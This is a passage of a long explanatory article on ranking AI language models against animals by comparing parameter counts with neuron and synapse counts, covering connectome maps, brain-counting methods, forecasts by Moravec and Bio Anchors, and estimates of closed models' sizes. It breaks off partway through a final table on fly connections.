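# Ranking AI models by animal neuron and synapse counts

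## How animal neurons and synapses are counted

An animal ranking places AI models on a scale of species by matching a model's size to the number of neurons or synapses in an animal's nervous system. For example, GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters. Lists that circulate online put the honeybee at about 1 billion synapses, so by this measure GPT-2 is somewhat larger than a bee's brain. The model's exact parameter count is easy to look up, but the bee's synapse count is much less certain. Judging how uncertain it is requires knowing how people count neurons and synapses.

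A neuron is a nerve cell, which receives signals from other cells and sends its own. A synapse is a contact through which one neuron passes a signal to another, and two neurons may share many of them. Most synapses are chemical, meaning the sending cell releases a substance that the receiving cell detects. Some are electrical, and counts often leave those out. A parameter is a number in an AI model that training adjusts. Most parameters scale a signal on its way from one unit of the network to another, so people usually match them with synapses and less often with neurons. Whether this match makes sense doesn't depend on how accurate the animal counts are.

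Researchers have mapped every neuron and a large share of the synapses in a few small animals. For bigger animals, they count the cells in a sample of tissue and scale up, which gives only a neuron count. Synapse totals for bigger animals tend to come from multiplying the neuron count by an assumed number of synapses per neuron, so they depend mostly on that assumption.

### Complete maps

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers image a brain in extremely thin layers with an electron microscope, and software then traces each cell from layer to layer. People correct the tracing by hand, which is the slowest step and takes years.

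The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimetre long, was the first animal to have its nervous system fully mapped. John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram, with 302 neurons, in 1986. The usual count of about 7,500 synapses combines roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscle, and 600 electrical contacts. Even in this simplest case, where researchers examined the whole nervous system, the total depends on what counts as a synapse.

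*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the FlyWire project's map of one adult female fruit fly's brain. The map took about 33 person-years of manual correction and contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million chemical synapses between them, or about 391 synapses per neuron.

The wiring diagram's 54.5 million synapses are only those whose sending and receiving sides both belong to traced neurons. The software detected about 130 million synapses. About 94% of the sending sides belonged to traced neurons, but only 45% of the receiving sides did, because most of these sit on thin twigs that are hard to connect to the rest of a neuron. Dividing all 130 million by the same number of neurons raises the ratio to about 930 synapses per neuron.

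A second map gives a higher figure. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, traced a male fly's brain together with its ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. The journal *Cell* has since published the work, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe it as the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. The map contains 166,691 neurons. The software found 312 million synaptic links, and 40.1% of these, about 125 million, have traced neurons at both ends. Counting only the links traced at both ends gives about 750 per neuron, while counting all of them gives about 1,870.

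Flies of one species presumably don't differ by that much. The two teams used different microscopes and detection software. Berg and colleagues estimate that a little under a fifth of the links they detected are false, and that they missed about a fifth of the real ones. Fly synapses can also be counted in more than one way, because one release site usually faces several receiving sites. Both teams count each of these links as a synapse. In the male, 46 million release sites account for all 312 million links, so counting release sites instead would give about 280 per neuron.

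### Samples

Nobody can yet trace every cell in a mouse brain, let alone a human one, so researchers estimate the total. In stereology, the older method, they cut the brain into sections, count the cells in small portions of the tissue and scale up to the whole. The optical fractionator is a form of stereology in which they count through the depth of a section under a microscope. Raji and Potter (2021) object in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* that such estimates are inaccurate where cells are unevenly distributed, unless researchers first divide the brain into many pieces that are more uniform.

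The isotropic fractionator removes the unevenness of brain tissue by dissolving it into a liquid, which *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains* (Stolte, 2021) calls "soup". Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced the method in 2005. In *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, a study of birds and reptiles, researchers grind a piece of brain in a detergent solution until only the cell nuclei remain, one per cell. They stain the nuclei with a dye that binds to DNA, bring the liquid to a known volume and keep it moving so that the nuclei spread evenly. Then they count the nuclei in at least four drops of 10 microlitres, and take more drops if the counts vary by more than about 10%.

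If the suspension fills 10 millilitres, or a thousand drops, and a drop holds 700 nuclei on average, the tissue had 700,000 cells. A second stain, an antibody that attaches to a protein found in neurons, shows what share of those cells were neurons. The method can't count synapses because the grinding destroys them.

Most of the mammal figures in animal rankings come from this technique. Herculano-Houzel and Lent reported 200 million neurons in the rat brain in 2005. With Bruno Mota, they reported 71 million for the mouse in 2006, and Frederico Azevedo and colleagues reported 86 billion for humans in 2009.

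The fly offers a rare chance to check the fractionator's accuracy, because its brain has been both counted this way and mapped. Raji and Potter counted 199,380 neurons per fly brain, with a standard error of 3,400. They dissolved brains three at a time because counts from single brains varied by about 25%, and pooling cut that to 8%. FlyWire was still unfinished, and they suggested that a complete map would provide an independent test of their method. Their count is 43% higher than FlyWire's.

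The male map's 166,691 lies between the two, but for an unrelated reason: it covers the nerve cord as well as the brain. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a 2026 paper on another female fly, puts the usual split at about 140,000 neurons in the brain and 20,000 in the cord. Some of the remaining difference comes from what each team includes at the edges of the nervous system. For instance, the male total includes sensory fibres whose cell bodies lie outside the nervous system's core, while the 2026 female map lacks around 9,400 visual neurons because its images are missing the outermost layer of the visual system.

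None of that helps with the 199,380, which is for the brain alone. If anything it should fall below FlyWire's total. About 19,000 of FlyWire's neurons only send fibres into the brain from the eyes, the other sense organs or the nerve cord. Their nuclei are elsewhere, and the fractionator works on nuclei. That leaves about 120,000 neurons to set against 199,380. Berg and colleagues, meanwhile, detected only 141,780 neuron nuclei in a male's brain and cord combined. A gap of nearly 80,000 is much too wide for sampling noise, so some systematic error in the fractionator count seems likelier, though it is hard to say which step produced it. (Raji and Potter's separate counts for the central brain and the optic lobes, the fly's visual areas, don't add up to their whole-brain figure either. They come to about 208,000.)

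The error may not be the same in mammals, which have far more tissue to sample, but there is no complete map of a mammal brain to check against.

### The honeybee's billion synapses

Two neuron counts for the honeybee are in common use, 960,000 and 613,000, and neither is quite what it looks like.

The oldest careful count gives a third number. Witthöft (1967), in *Absolute Anzahl und Verteilung der Zellen im Hirn der Honigbiene*, cut a worker honeybee's brain into slices 0.006 millimetres thick, drew the nuclei on paper at 1,120 times their size, and counted the drawings. He did this for one half of the brain and doubled the result to get 851,458 cells. He put the error at 15% either way, mainly because slicing sometimes cuts a nucleus in two, so that it is counted twice. A little over 5% of the cells were glia, the supporting cells of the nervous system. That leaves roughly 810,000 neurons,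 the figure cited from him in *Arthropod spatial cognition*, a review of how insects and their relatives navigate.

The figure of 960,000 neurons comes from a 2001 review of bee cognition by Randolf Menzel and Martin Giurfa, according to *Number of neurons in brain*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities. It falls within Witthöft's margin, which extends up to about 979,000, so it may not come from a new count.

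The 613,000 figure comes from a new count that R. Keating Godfrey, Mira Swartzlander and Wulfila Gronenberg published in 2021, after adapting the isotropic fractionator to bees, wasps and ants. It is the number of all brain cells, with a spread of 128,000, according to a passage from the paper that albertcardona quotes in an online post, though people often repeat it as a number of neurons. In the same passage, the team notes that it is lower than the earlier estimate from brain sections. It is lower even though the samples included the retinas, according to the team's data page, *Data accompanying manuscript* (2021). Subtracting Witthöft's 5% for glia leaves about 580,000 neurons. The fractionator gave a number well above the map in the fly and well below the section count in the bee, which rules out any simple correction.

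The figure of 1 billion synapses often appears beside the honeybee's 960,000 neurons, but it isn't in the sentence that BioNumbers reproduces from Menzel and Giurfa's review. That sentence gives only the brain's neuron count and its volume, about 1 cubic millimetre. The figure can't be a full count, because the largest brain map in existence is a fly's. It could be a rounded estimate that assumes either 1,000 synapses per neuron or one synapse per cubic micrometre of brain.

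Redoing the multiplication with better-documented ratios gives the following.

| Synapses per neuron | Where the ratio comes from | Bee with 613,000 neurons | Bee with 960,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 391 | Female fly brain, synapses between traced neurons | 0.24 billion | 0.38 billion |
| 750 | Male fly, synapses between traced neurons | 0.46 billion | 0.72 billion |
| 930 | Female fly brain, all detected synapses | 0.57 billion | 0.89 billion |
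| 1,870 | Male fly, all detected links | 1.15 billion | 1.80 billion |
| 7,000 | Figure often quoted for humans | 4.3 billion | 6.7 billion |

The top row is a lower bound, because it uses the published wiring diagram of another insect, which leaves out more than half of the synapses that the software found. The bottom row is poorly supported, since nothing suggests that a bee's neurons are wired as densely as those of a human cortex. The rows in between bracket the figure of one billion fairly well.

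A second estimate, based on volume, is higher. Dorkenwald and colleagues found 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre in the parts of the fly brain where synapses lie. If half of the bee brain's cubic millimetre were tissue of that kind, which is only a guess, the bee would have 3.7 billion synapses.

Both methods treat a bee's brain as a scaled-up fly brain, but the two differ in their mushroom bodies, paired structures involved in learning and memory. Witthöft found 40% of the worker bee's brain cells there, whereas the fly's mushroom bodies hold only a few thousand neurons. If mushroom body cells have unusually many or few synapses, the bee's average number of synapses per neuron will differ from the fly's. That ratio also varies between animals. It is about 25 in the roundworm and near 170 in a newly hatched fly larva, based on the rounded figures of 3,000 neurons and half a million synapses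 that Dorkenwald and colleagues give.

The figure of one billion is not based on a measurement, but it may still be right to within a factor of about four. GPT-2, first ranked slightly above one bee, is equivalent to about six bees using the lowest figure in the table and less than a quarter of a bee using the highest.

### Mouse, rat, cat and human

The table below lists the numbers that rankings use. The synapse totals for the roundworm and the fly come from maps. The other totals are inferred, because nobody has mapped a whole brain of those species. The last column gives the number of synapses per neuron.

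| Animal | Neurons | Source, year and method | Synapses | Status of synapse figure | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | White and colleagues, 1986, complete map | about 7,500 | measured | 25 |
| Fruit fly, female brain | 139,255 | Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024, complete map | 54.5 million | measured, traced neurons only | 391 |
| Fruit fly, male brain and cord | 166,691 | Berg and colleagues, 2025, complete map | 125 million | measured, traced neurons only | 750 |
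| Fruit fly, brain | 199,380 | Raji and Potter, 2021, isotropic fractionator | none | | |
| Honeybee | about 810,000 | Witthöft, 1967, count from sections | none | | |
| Honeybee | 613,000 (all cells) | Godfrey and colleagues, 2021, isotropic fractionator | none | | |
| Honeybee | 960,000 | Menzel and Giurfa, 2001, review | about 1 billion | inferred | 1,040 |
| Mouse | 71 million | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, 2006, isotropic fractionator | about 1 trillion | inferred | 14,100 |
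| Rat | 200 million | Herculano-Houzel and Lent, 2005, isotropic fractionator | about 0.45 trillion | inferred | 2,200 |
| Cat | about 760 million | widely copied figure | about 10 trillion | inferred | 13,200 |
| Human | 86 billion | Azevedo and colleagues, 2009, isotropic fractionator | about 150 trillion | inferred | 1,700 |

The last column gives reason to doubt some of these figures. The mouse and rat counts both come from the most widely used online list, which gives the rat nearly three times as many neurons as the mouse but less than half as many synapses. For both counts to be right, a mouse neuron would need about six times as many synapses as a rat neuron. Because the two species are closely related, it is much more likely that the two synapse totals rest on different assumptions.

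If one of the synapse counts is wrong, it is probably the mouse's. In 2025 the MICrONS Consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and roughly half a billion synapses. That is about 0.5 synapses per cubic micrometre, consistent with the figure of less than 1 that Dorkenwald and colleagues cite for mammalian cortex. A whole mouse brain takes up a little under half a cubic centimetre, so it would hold about 0.2 trillion synapses at the MICrONS density, and under 0.5 trillion even at 1 per cubic micrometre. Applying the rat's ratio of synapses to neurons to the mouse's 71 million neurons gives 0.16 trillion, close to the MICrONS-based estimate. One piece of visual cortex is limited evidence about a whole brain, and other regions may well be denser, but they would have to be several times denser for the total to reach a trillion.

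A correction of that size moves models far up or down a ranking. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters. That is about a sixth of a mouse's synapse count if the mouse has 1 trillion synapses, and about seven-eighths if it has 0.2 trillion.

The table's figure of 150 trillion synapses for the human brain seems to be a total for only the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The often-quoted average of 7,000 synapses per neuron describes cortical neurons. The optical fractionator gives about 21 billion of these (the isotropic fractionator gives 16 billion), and 21 billion times 7,000 is 147 trillion. Applying the same average to all 86 billion neurons in the brain gives about 600 trillion. The true whole-brain number is higher than 150 trillion but probably nowhere near 600 trillion, because most neurons outside the cortex are tiny cells in the cerebellum that receive only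 a handful of synapses each.

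## How forecasters and commentators match models to animals

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the first well-known ranking of machines against animals. He compared computers with brains by speed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). The rankings of the 2020s mostly compare size instead, counting each parameter as one synapse.

### Moravec's scale

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, bases his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because a computer can also do the retina's job. The retina is the layer at the back of the eye that senses light and begins to process the image. He estimates that it checks about a million points for edges and motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions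 per second, which is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The human brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimates that matching it takes 100 million MIPS.

In the mid-1980s, Moravec scaled from retina to brain by number of neurons instead of volume and got 10 trillion instructions per second, or 10 million MIPS. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. A plain count gives both the same weight. The switch raised his estimate tenfold, and would have raised it more if he had started from the neuron counts in the 1998 paper. That paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would put the brain at only 1 million MIPS.

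Moravec found some support in chess for his estimate of the human brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no independent way to determine that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have seemed about as plausible.

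Once Moravec had a rate for brain tissue, he could place any animal on the scale, but his placements varied, as the table shows. The figures come from the 1998 paper, a book chapter of the same year (Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*), an essay (Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*) and a 2008 *Scientific American* article, *Rise of the Robots*.

| Animal | MIPS, 1998 | MIPS, 2000 | MIPS, 2008 |
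|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | 1 (chapter) or 100 (paper, housefly) | 10 | 10 |
| Guppy | | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Lizard | | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Rat | | 50,000 | |
| Mouse | | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Monkey | | 5 million | 5 million |
| Human | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |

Moravec derived the housefly's 100 MIPS by counting neurons, a method he had given up for the human brain. He divided the human brain's 100 million MIPS by its 100 billion neurons, got 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, and multiplied by the fly's 100,000 neurons. The 2000 essay puts a "mouselike" mind at twice the power of a rat's brain, although the rat's is bigger. Scaled by brain weight, a mouse would need only about 30,000 MIPS. The animal names are best read as rough labels for orders of magnitude.

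Moravec nonetheless attached dates to them, forecasting in the 2008 article that by 2010 robots as big as people would have abilities similar in many respects to a lizard's and would vacuum, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Mouse-like and monkey-like generations would follow, and robots with human intellectual abilities would arrive by 2040. The computing power for the lizard-like robots was available on time. According to the Scientific American article, a few high-end desktop computers had already reached 50,000 MIPS, more than twice what he thought a lizard needed. The general-purpose household robots did not arrive by 2010.

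Moravec also estimated the brain's memory by assuming that each of its 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, which gives 100 million megabytes. Later rankings similarly match what a machine stores with an animal's synapses, but they count parameters instead of bytes.

### One parameter per synapse

Bio Anchors is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates when someone could afford to train a model about ten times the size of a human brain, and uses that estimate to forecast when AI will become powerful enough to transform the world. To compare models with brains, the method essentially equates parameters with synapses, according to Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 summary for lay readers. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so a model of the same size has about 100 trillion parameters.

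Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used the same rule to place existing models. He took the mouse's 1 trillion synapses from Wikipedia and described GPT-3 as a bit smaller than a mouse brain. GPT-3 has about a sixth as many parameters as a mouse has synapses, which is a small difference only on a scale that runs from a billion to 100 trillion. He placed large models from before 2020 in the range of a honeybee, which fits GPT-2. Microsoft's Turing NLG, the largest language model until GPT-3, appeared in February 2020 with 17 billion parameters, 17 times the honeybee's synapse count.

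Forecasters can also use these placements to test the Bio Anchors forecast. Karnofsky suggests comparing what models can do with what animals with similarly sized brains can do. If the models seem more capable, Bio Anchors may be overestimating how large a transformative model has to be.

Karnofsky left out mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each piece of text, and didn't give his reasons. If he had included Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model from January 2021 with 1.6 trillion parameters, the largest model of 2021 would have ranked well above the mouse.

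### Which part of the brain to count

The comparison soon turned into a joke unit, "beepower", equal to a billion parameters, which makes GPT-3 a 175-bee model. The billion comes from a different calculation than Karnofsky's. It starts with the 170,000 neurons in the bee's mushroom bodies, on the grounds that these are the insect's nearest equivalent to a cerebral cortex. That number is reduced to 140,000 to allow for overcounting, then multiplied by 7,000 synapses per neuron, the human figure, to give 980 million synapses.

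The starting figure of 170,000 cells is probably half what it should be. Witthöft's count implies about 340,000 cells in a worker bee's two mushroom bodies, so 170,000 seems to cover only one of them. Counting both would make a bee equivalent to about 2 billion parameters. The original estimate matches the usual figure of a billion for the whole bee brain only because its low neuron count and high number of synapses per neuron roughly cancel out.

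For bigger animals, the rule still multiplies by 7,000 but counts only forebrain neurons. GPT-3 corresponds to about 25 million forebrain neurons, roughly as many as a hedgehog or a quail has.

If each parameter is treated as a synapse, GPT-3 ranks above a mouse when only the mouse's cortex is counted and below it when the whole brain is. A mouse has about 14 million neurons in its cortex, which at 7,000 synapses per neuron gives 98 billion synapses. GPT-3 has nearly twice that many parameters, but less than a fifth of Karnofsky's whole-brain figure of 1 trillion.

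A ranking that leaves out part of the brain needs a reason for keeping the rest. There is a decent case for matching a model with the regions that do the same job. A language model doesn't move limbs or keep a heart beating, so it may not need a counterpart to the tissue that does. In humans, Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the regions most closely tied to language, take up perhaps 3 to 6% of the cortex. If the cortex has 16 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, that comes to between 0.5 and 1 trillion synapses. GPT-3 falls a few times short of this, while PaLM, a Google model from 2022 with 540 billion parameters, is inside the range. So on this view the language models of 2022 were already about as large as the human tissue they should be compared with. (At 7,000 synapses per neuron they were still several times too small.)

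The approach gives stranger results for hearing and vision. Hearing takes up about 7% of the human cortex, or roughly 1 trillion synapses at the same rate, yet OpenAI's Whisper transcribes speech about as well as people do with around 1.5 billion parameters. Vision takes up about 30%, or 5 trillion synapses, while good image classifiers had around 100 million parameters by 2022. The brain's auditory and visual regions probably do far more than transcribe words and name objects, though the brain could instead be extremely wasteful. The boundaries are uncertain too, since Broca's area also helps to control speech movements.

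Matching models to brain regions by task cannot place a language model in a ranking of animals, because a mouse, for example, has no language region.

### LeCun's cat

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared language models with a house cat in February 2024, in an onstage interview at the World Government Summit in Dubai. He was arguing that cats are still smarter than the best models. According to the Observer's *Meta’s A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024), he said a cat has 800 million neurons and multiplied by 2,000 to get 1.6 trillion synapses, which he said was about the number of parameters in the largest language models.

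The Observer lists GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters and GPT-4 at a reported eight models of 220 billion each. The GPT-4 total would be 1.76 trillion, slightly more than the count for a cat. GPT-3.5 would have about a ninth of the cat's count. OpenAI never confirmed the GPT-4 figure, so placing that model near a cat depends on a rumour.

LeCun's estimate of the number of synapses in a cat's brain is only 1.6 times Karnofsky's estimate for a mouse, although cats have about eleven times as many neurons as mice. It is also less than a sixth of Wikipedia's figure for a cat, which is 10 trillion. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the number of synapses per neuron. LeCun assumed 2,000, while Wikipedia's totals for both animals work out to 13,000 or 14,000.

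Either ratio keeps the mouse and the cat a sensible distance apart. At LeCun's ratio the mouse has 0.14 trillion synapses and the cat 1.6 trillion, and at Wikipedia's they have 1 trillion and 10 trillion. Combining Wikipedia's mouse with LeCun's cat narrows the gap misleadingly. A model with 1.3 trillion parameters would then seem to fall midway between the two animals, although it equals about nine mice at LeCun's ratio and about an eighth of a cat at Wikipedia's. GPT-3's position also changes again, because at 2,000 synapses per neuron it has more parameters than a mouse's whole brain has synapses.

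### Centaur, the worm and the fly

*Not playing around*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, compares the language model Centaur with two animals whose synapses researchers have mapped. Centaur has more than 70 billion parameters and was adapted to predict how people behave in psychology experiments. Measured by connections between neurons, the essay puts it at about 10 million times the size of a roundworm and 1,000 times the size of a fruit fly.

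Both figures check out. Dividing 70 billion by the worm's 7,500 synapses gives 9.3 million. Dividing it by the fly's synapse count gives about 1,300 with the female's wiring diagram (54.5 million synapses) and 560 with the male's (125 million). That twofold uncertainty is very small for this subject.

The essay uses the comparison to argue for simpler models. Worms and flies also make decisions and learn from rewards, so a model a thousand times larger than a fly's brain may be unwieldy for studying such behaviour. The essay also notes that neurons have other adjustable properties, such as their thresholds and signalling speeds, so counting connections alone probably exaggerates how much larger the model is.

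### The models of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count, so only the animal's count was uncertain in a comparison. The companies behind the leading closed models no longer publish parameter counts, so anyone ranking these models has to estimate both the model's count and the animal's.

A few parameter counts come from the companies. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. Anthropic's Claude Mythos is rumoured to have 10 trillion, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

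*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) proposes estimating a closed model's size from how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. A model can't work out the founding year of a minor journal by reasoning, so it has to store it, and storage takes parameters. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty and tested models of known size. In the current version of the paper, which uses 93 such models, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then uses this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its score. The estimate is sensitive to small differences in score, and five extra points double it.

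The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Researchers Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code for their post *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and got about 1.5 trillion after making two corrections. One was to remove 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else.

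Their other correction concerned the scoring. Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer, and small models guess so often that their scores on hard questions should have been well below zero. His code raised those negative scores to zero, although he wrote in his paper that it didn't. This made small models look better than they were and flattened the line relating size to score, so that a slightly higher score implied a much larger model.

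Benjamin and Lawrence think the drop to 1.5 trillion shows how fragile the method is, and they don't offer that figure as the true size. Li largely agreed. In a reply under their post, he listed estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, depending on the settings, and wrote that he should have reported a range. His revised paper no longer penalises wrong answers and puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion that includes both disputed figures.

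Li estimates that Grok 4 has 2.0 trillion parameters, with a range of 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. Musk's figure of 3 trillion falls within that range, but the range is so wide that this is only a rough check. The method also underestimates cautious models, because declining to answer earns no points. Li's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which he attributes to more frequent refusals. Taken at face value, these estimates would move Opus from somewhat above Karnofsky's figure for a mouse to about a quarter of it.

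Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have published sizes, but most of the large ones are mixture-of-experts models, which have one count for total parameters and another for those used at a time. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 1 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion at a time. Its total matches Karnofsky's figure for a mouse, while the number it uses at a time is about 32 times the figure for a bee.

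The total parameter count is probably a better choice than the active count. Li found that it predicts factual knowledge better. Benjamin and Lawrence think part of that advantage is a statistical artefact, since the active counts in the sample hardly vary. Still, their other comparisons showed that a model with 600 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, recalls facts about as well as an ordinary model of the same total size. The total is also closer to how synapses are counted, since an animal's count includes those that are silent at a given moment. The active count would suit a ranking by speed, like Moravec's, because it largely determines how much computation each word takes.

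The next table gives each model's size as a multiple of a mouse brain and of a cat brain, using two estimates for each animal. The smaller mouse estimate comes from the density of synapses in mouse cortex, and the larger one is Karnofsky's. The smaller cat estimate is LeCun's, and the larger one is Wikipedia's.

| Model | Parameters | Basis | Mice (0.2 trillion) | Mice (1 trillion) | Cats (1.6 trillion) | Cats (10 trillion) |
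|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | published | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Kimi K2.5, active | 32 billion | published | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Kimi K2.5, total | 1 trillion | published | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, total | 1.6 trillion | published | 8 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Grok 4 | 3 trillion | Musk | 15 | 3 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5, low | 1.5 trillion | Benjamin and Lawrence | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
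| GPT-5.5, revised | 4.7 trillion | Li | 24 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 9.7 trillion | Li, first version | 49 | 9.7 | 6 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 could be equivalent to anywhere from about a seventh of a cat to six cats. This range is fortyfold because estimates of the model's size vary by a little over sixfold, as do estimates of the cat's synapse count. The highest estimate for GPT-5.5 is about a tenth of the 100 trillion parameters that Bio Anchors assigns to a human brain.

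## Whether a parameter can stand for a synapse

A synapse, like a parameter, has a strength that learning adjusts. That is most of the case for treating the two as equivalent. The rest is that both seem to store a few bits. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so five bits can tell 32 values apart.)

### Bits per synapse and per parameter

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues worked out how finely the brain sets a synapse's strength by comparing synapses that should be equally strong. In the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory, a sending fibre sometimes makes two synapses on the same branch of the receiving neuron. Both have the same history of signals, so any difference between them reflects imprecision. The team measured the knobs on which these synapses sit, because a bigger knob means a stronger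 synapse. In 17 pairs, knob sizes typically varied by about 8% within a pair, while sizes across the whole sample varied 60-fold. About 26 distinguishable sizes fit into that range, or 4.7 bits.

The follow-up, *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024), sorted the knobs into size classes instead. It found 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits per synapse. It reanalysed the same tissue, so it checks the calculation more than the biology.

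*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives a lower range, 1.9 to 3.4 bits. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* describes synapse size in mouse visual cortex as the sum of a two-valued part and a continuously varying part. When two synapses joined the same pair of cells, only the two-valued parts matched. If a match indicates stored information, as Bartol's method assumes, those synapses may hold little more than one bit.

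*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a parameter can store by training small language models on random strings, which a model can predict better than chance only by memorising them. The team enlarged the training set until the amount memorised stopped rising, then divided that amount by the number of parameters and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels and got 0.78 bits per parameter, so the result depends heavily on the set-up.

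At the extremes, a synapse could hold anywhere from a quarter as much as a parameter to six times as much. That is decent agreement by the standards of animal rankings, but the two figures measure different things. Bartol and colleagues counted the settings that one synapse can take. Morris and colleagues measured how much a whole trained network retains, which is far less than the 16 bits each parameter occupies. A brain may likewise be able to recover well under 4.7 bits per synapse. A closer counterpart to Bartol's figure is the precision to which engineers can round a model's parameters without losing much performance, often eight bits or even four.

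### Neurons that do more than add

Counting a synapse as one parameter also assumes that a neuron is about as simple as a unit in an artificial network, which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this by training networks to reproduce the output of one large neuron from the cortex, given the same inputs. They needed a network seven layers deep, though the version published in 2021 gives five to eight layers. According to *In the Spotlight*, a page from the Hebrew University's brain research centre (ELSC), the network needed 600 to 900 artificial units.

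St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, concluded that comparisons probably underestimate animal brains if they ignore how many artificial neurons it takes to imitate a biological one. For a ranking by neurons, the correction would be nearly a thousandfold. The correction for a ranking by synapses is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many parameters the imitation needs for each synapse of the biological neuron.

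The usual reply is that copying everything a cell does may take far more computation than copying what it contributes to a task. For instance, predicting every voltage in a pocket calculator's chip takes vastly more computation than doing the same arithmetic. Beniaguev and colleagues imitated the full behavior of a detailed neuron simulation, and ELSC leaves open how much of that complexity the brain uses.

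Some evidence from flies supports the reply. Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of the fly brain in 2024. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that every neuron in the simulation has identical settings and simply accumulates input until it reaches a threshold. The simulation still predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions. But feeding reflexes are simple, and fly neurons differ from cortical neurons. The reply suggests that 900 units is an upper limit on what a cortical neuron contributes, but it doesn't show that the right number is one.

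### Synapses or connections

One pair of neurons in a partial map of the fly's central brain shares 6,039 synapses, according to *Physical networks as network-of-networks*. An artificial network normally has one parameter for each pair of connected units, so a fly's "parameter count" depends on whether the synapses between two neurons are counted together or separately.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, merged the FlyWire synapses this way and counted 2,613,129 connections. That is a twenty-first of the 54.5 million synapses, but merging explains only part of the drop, because the team also discarded pairs with fewer than five synapses to reduce errors. The connections they kept average 12.6 synapses each, or about 33 million in total. The other 21.6 million or so must belong to pairs with one to four synapses, which means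 between 5.4 and 21.6 million further connections. Without the cut-off, then, the female fly has somewhere between 8 and 24 million. (Lin's version of the map had slightly fewer neurons than the final one, so these limits are approximate.)

A direct count exists for the male fly. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) merged the fly's 124 million synapses into 25.6 million connections, without such a cut-off. The table shows how many flies GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters would equal under each rule.

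| Fly | What counts as one parameter | Count | GPT-2 in flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | each synapse | 54.5 million | 28 |
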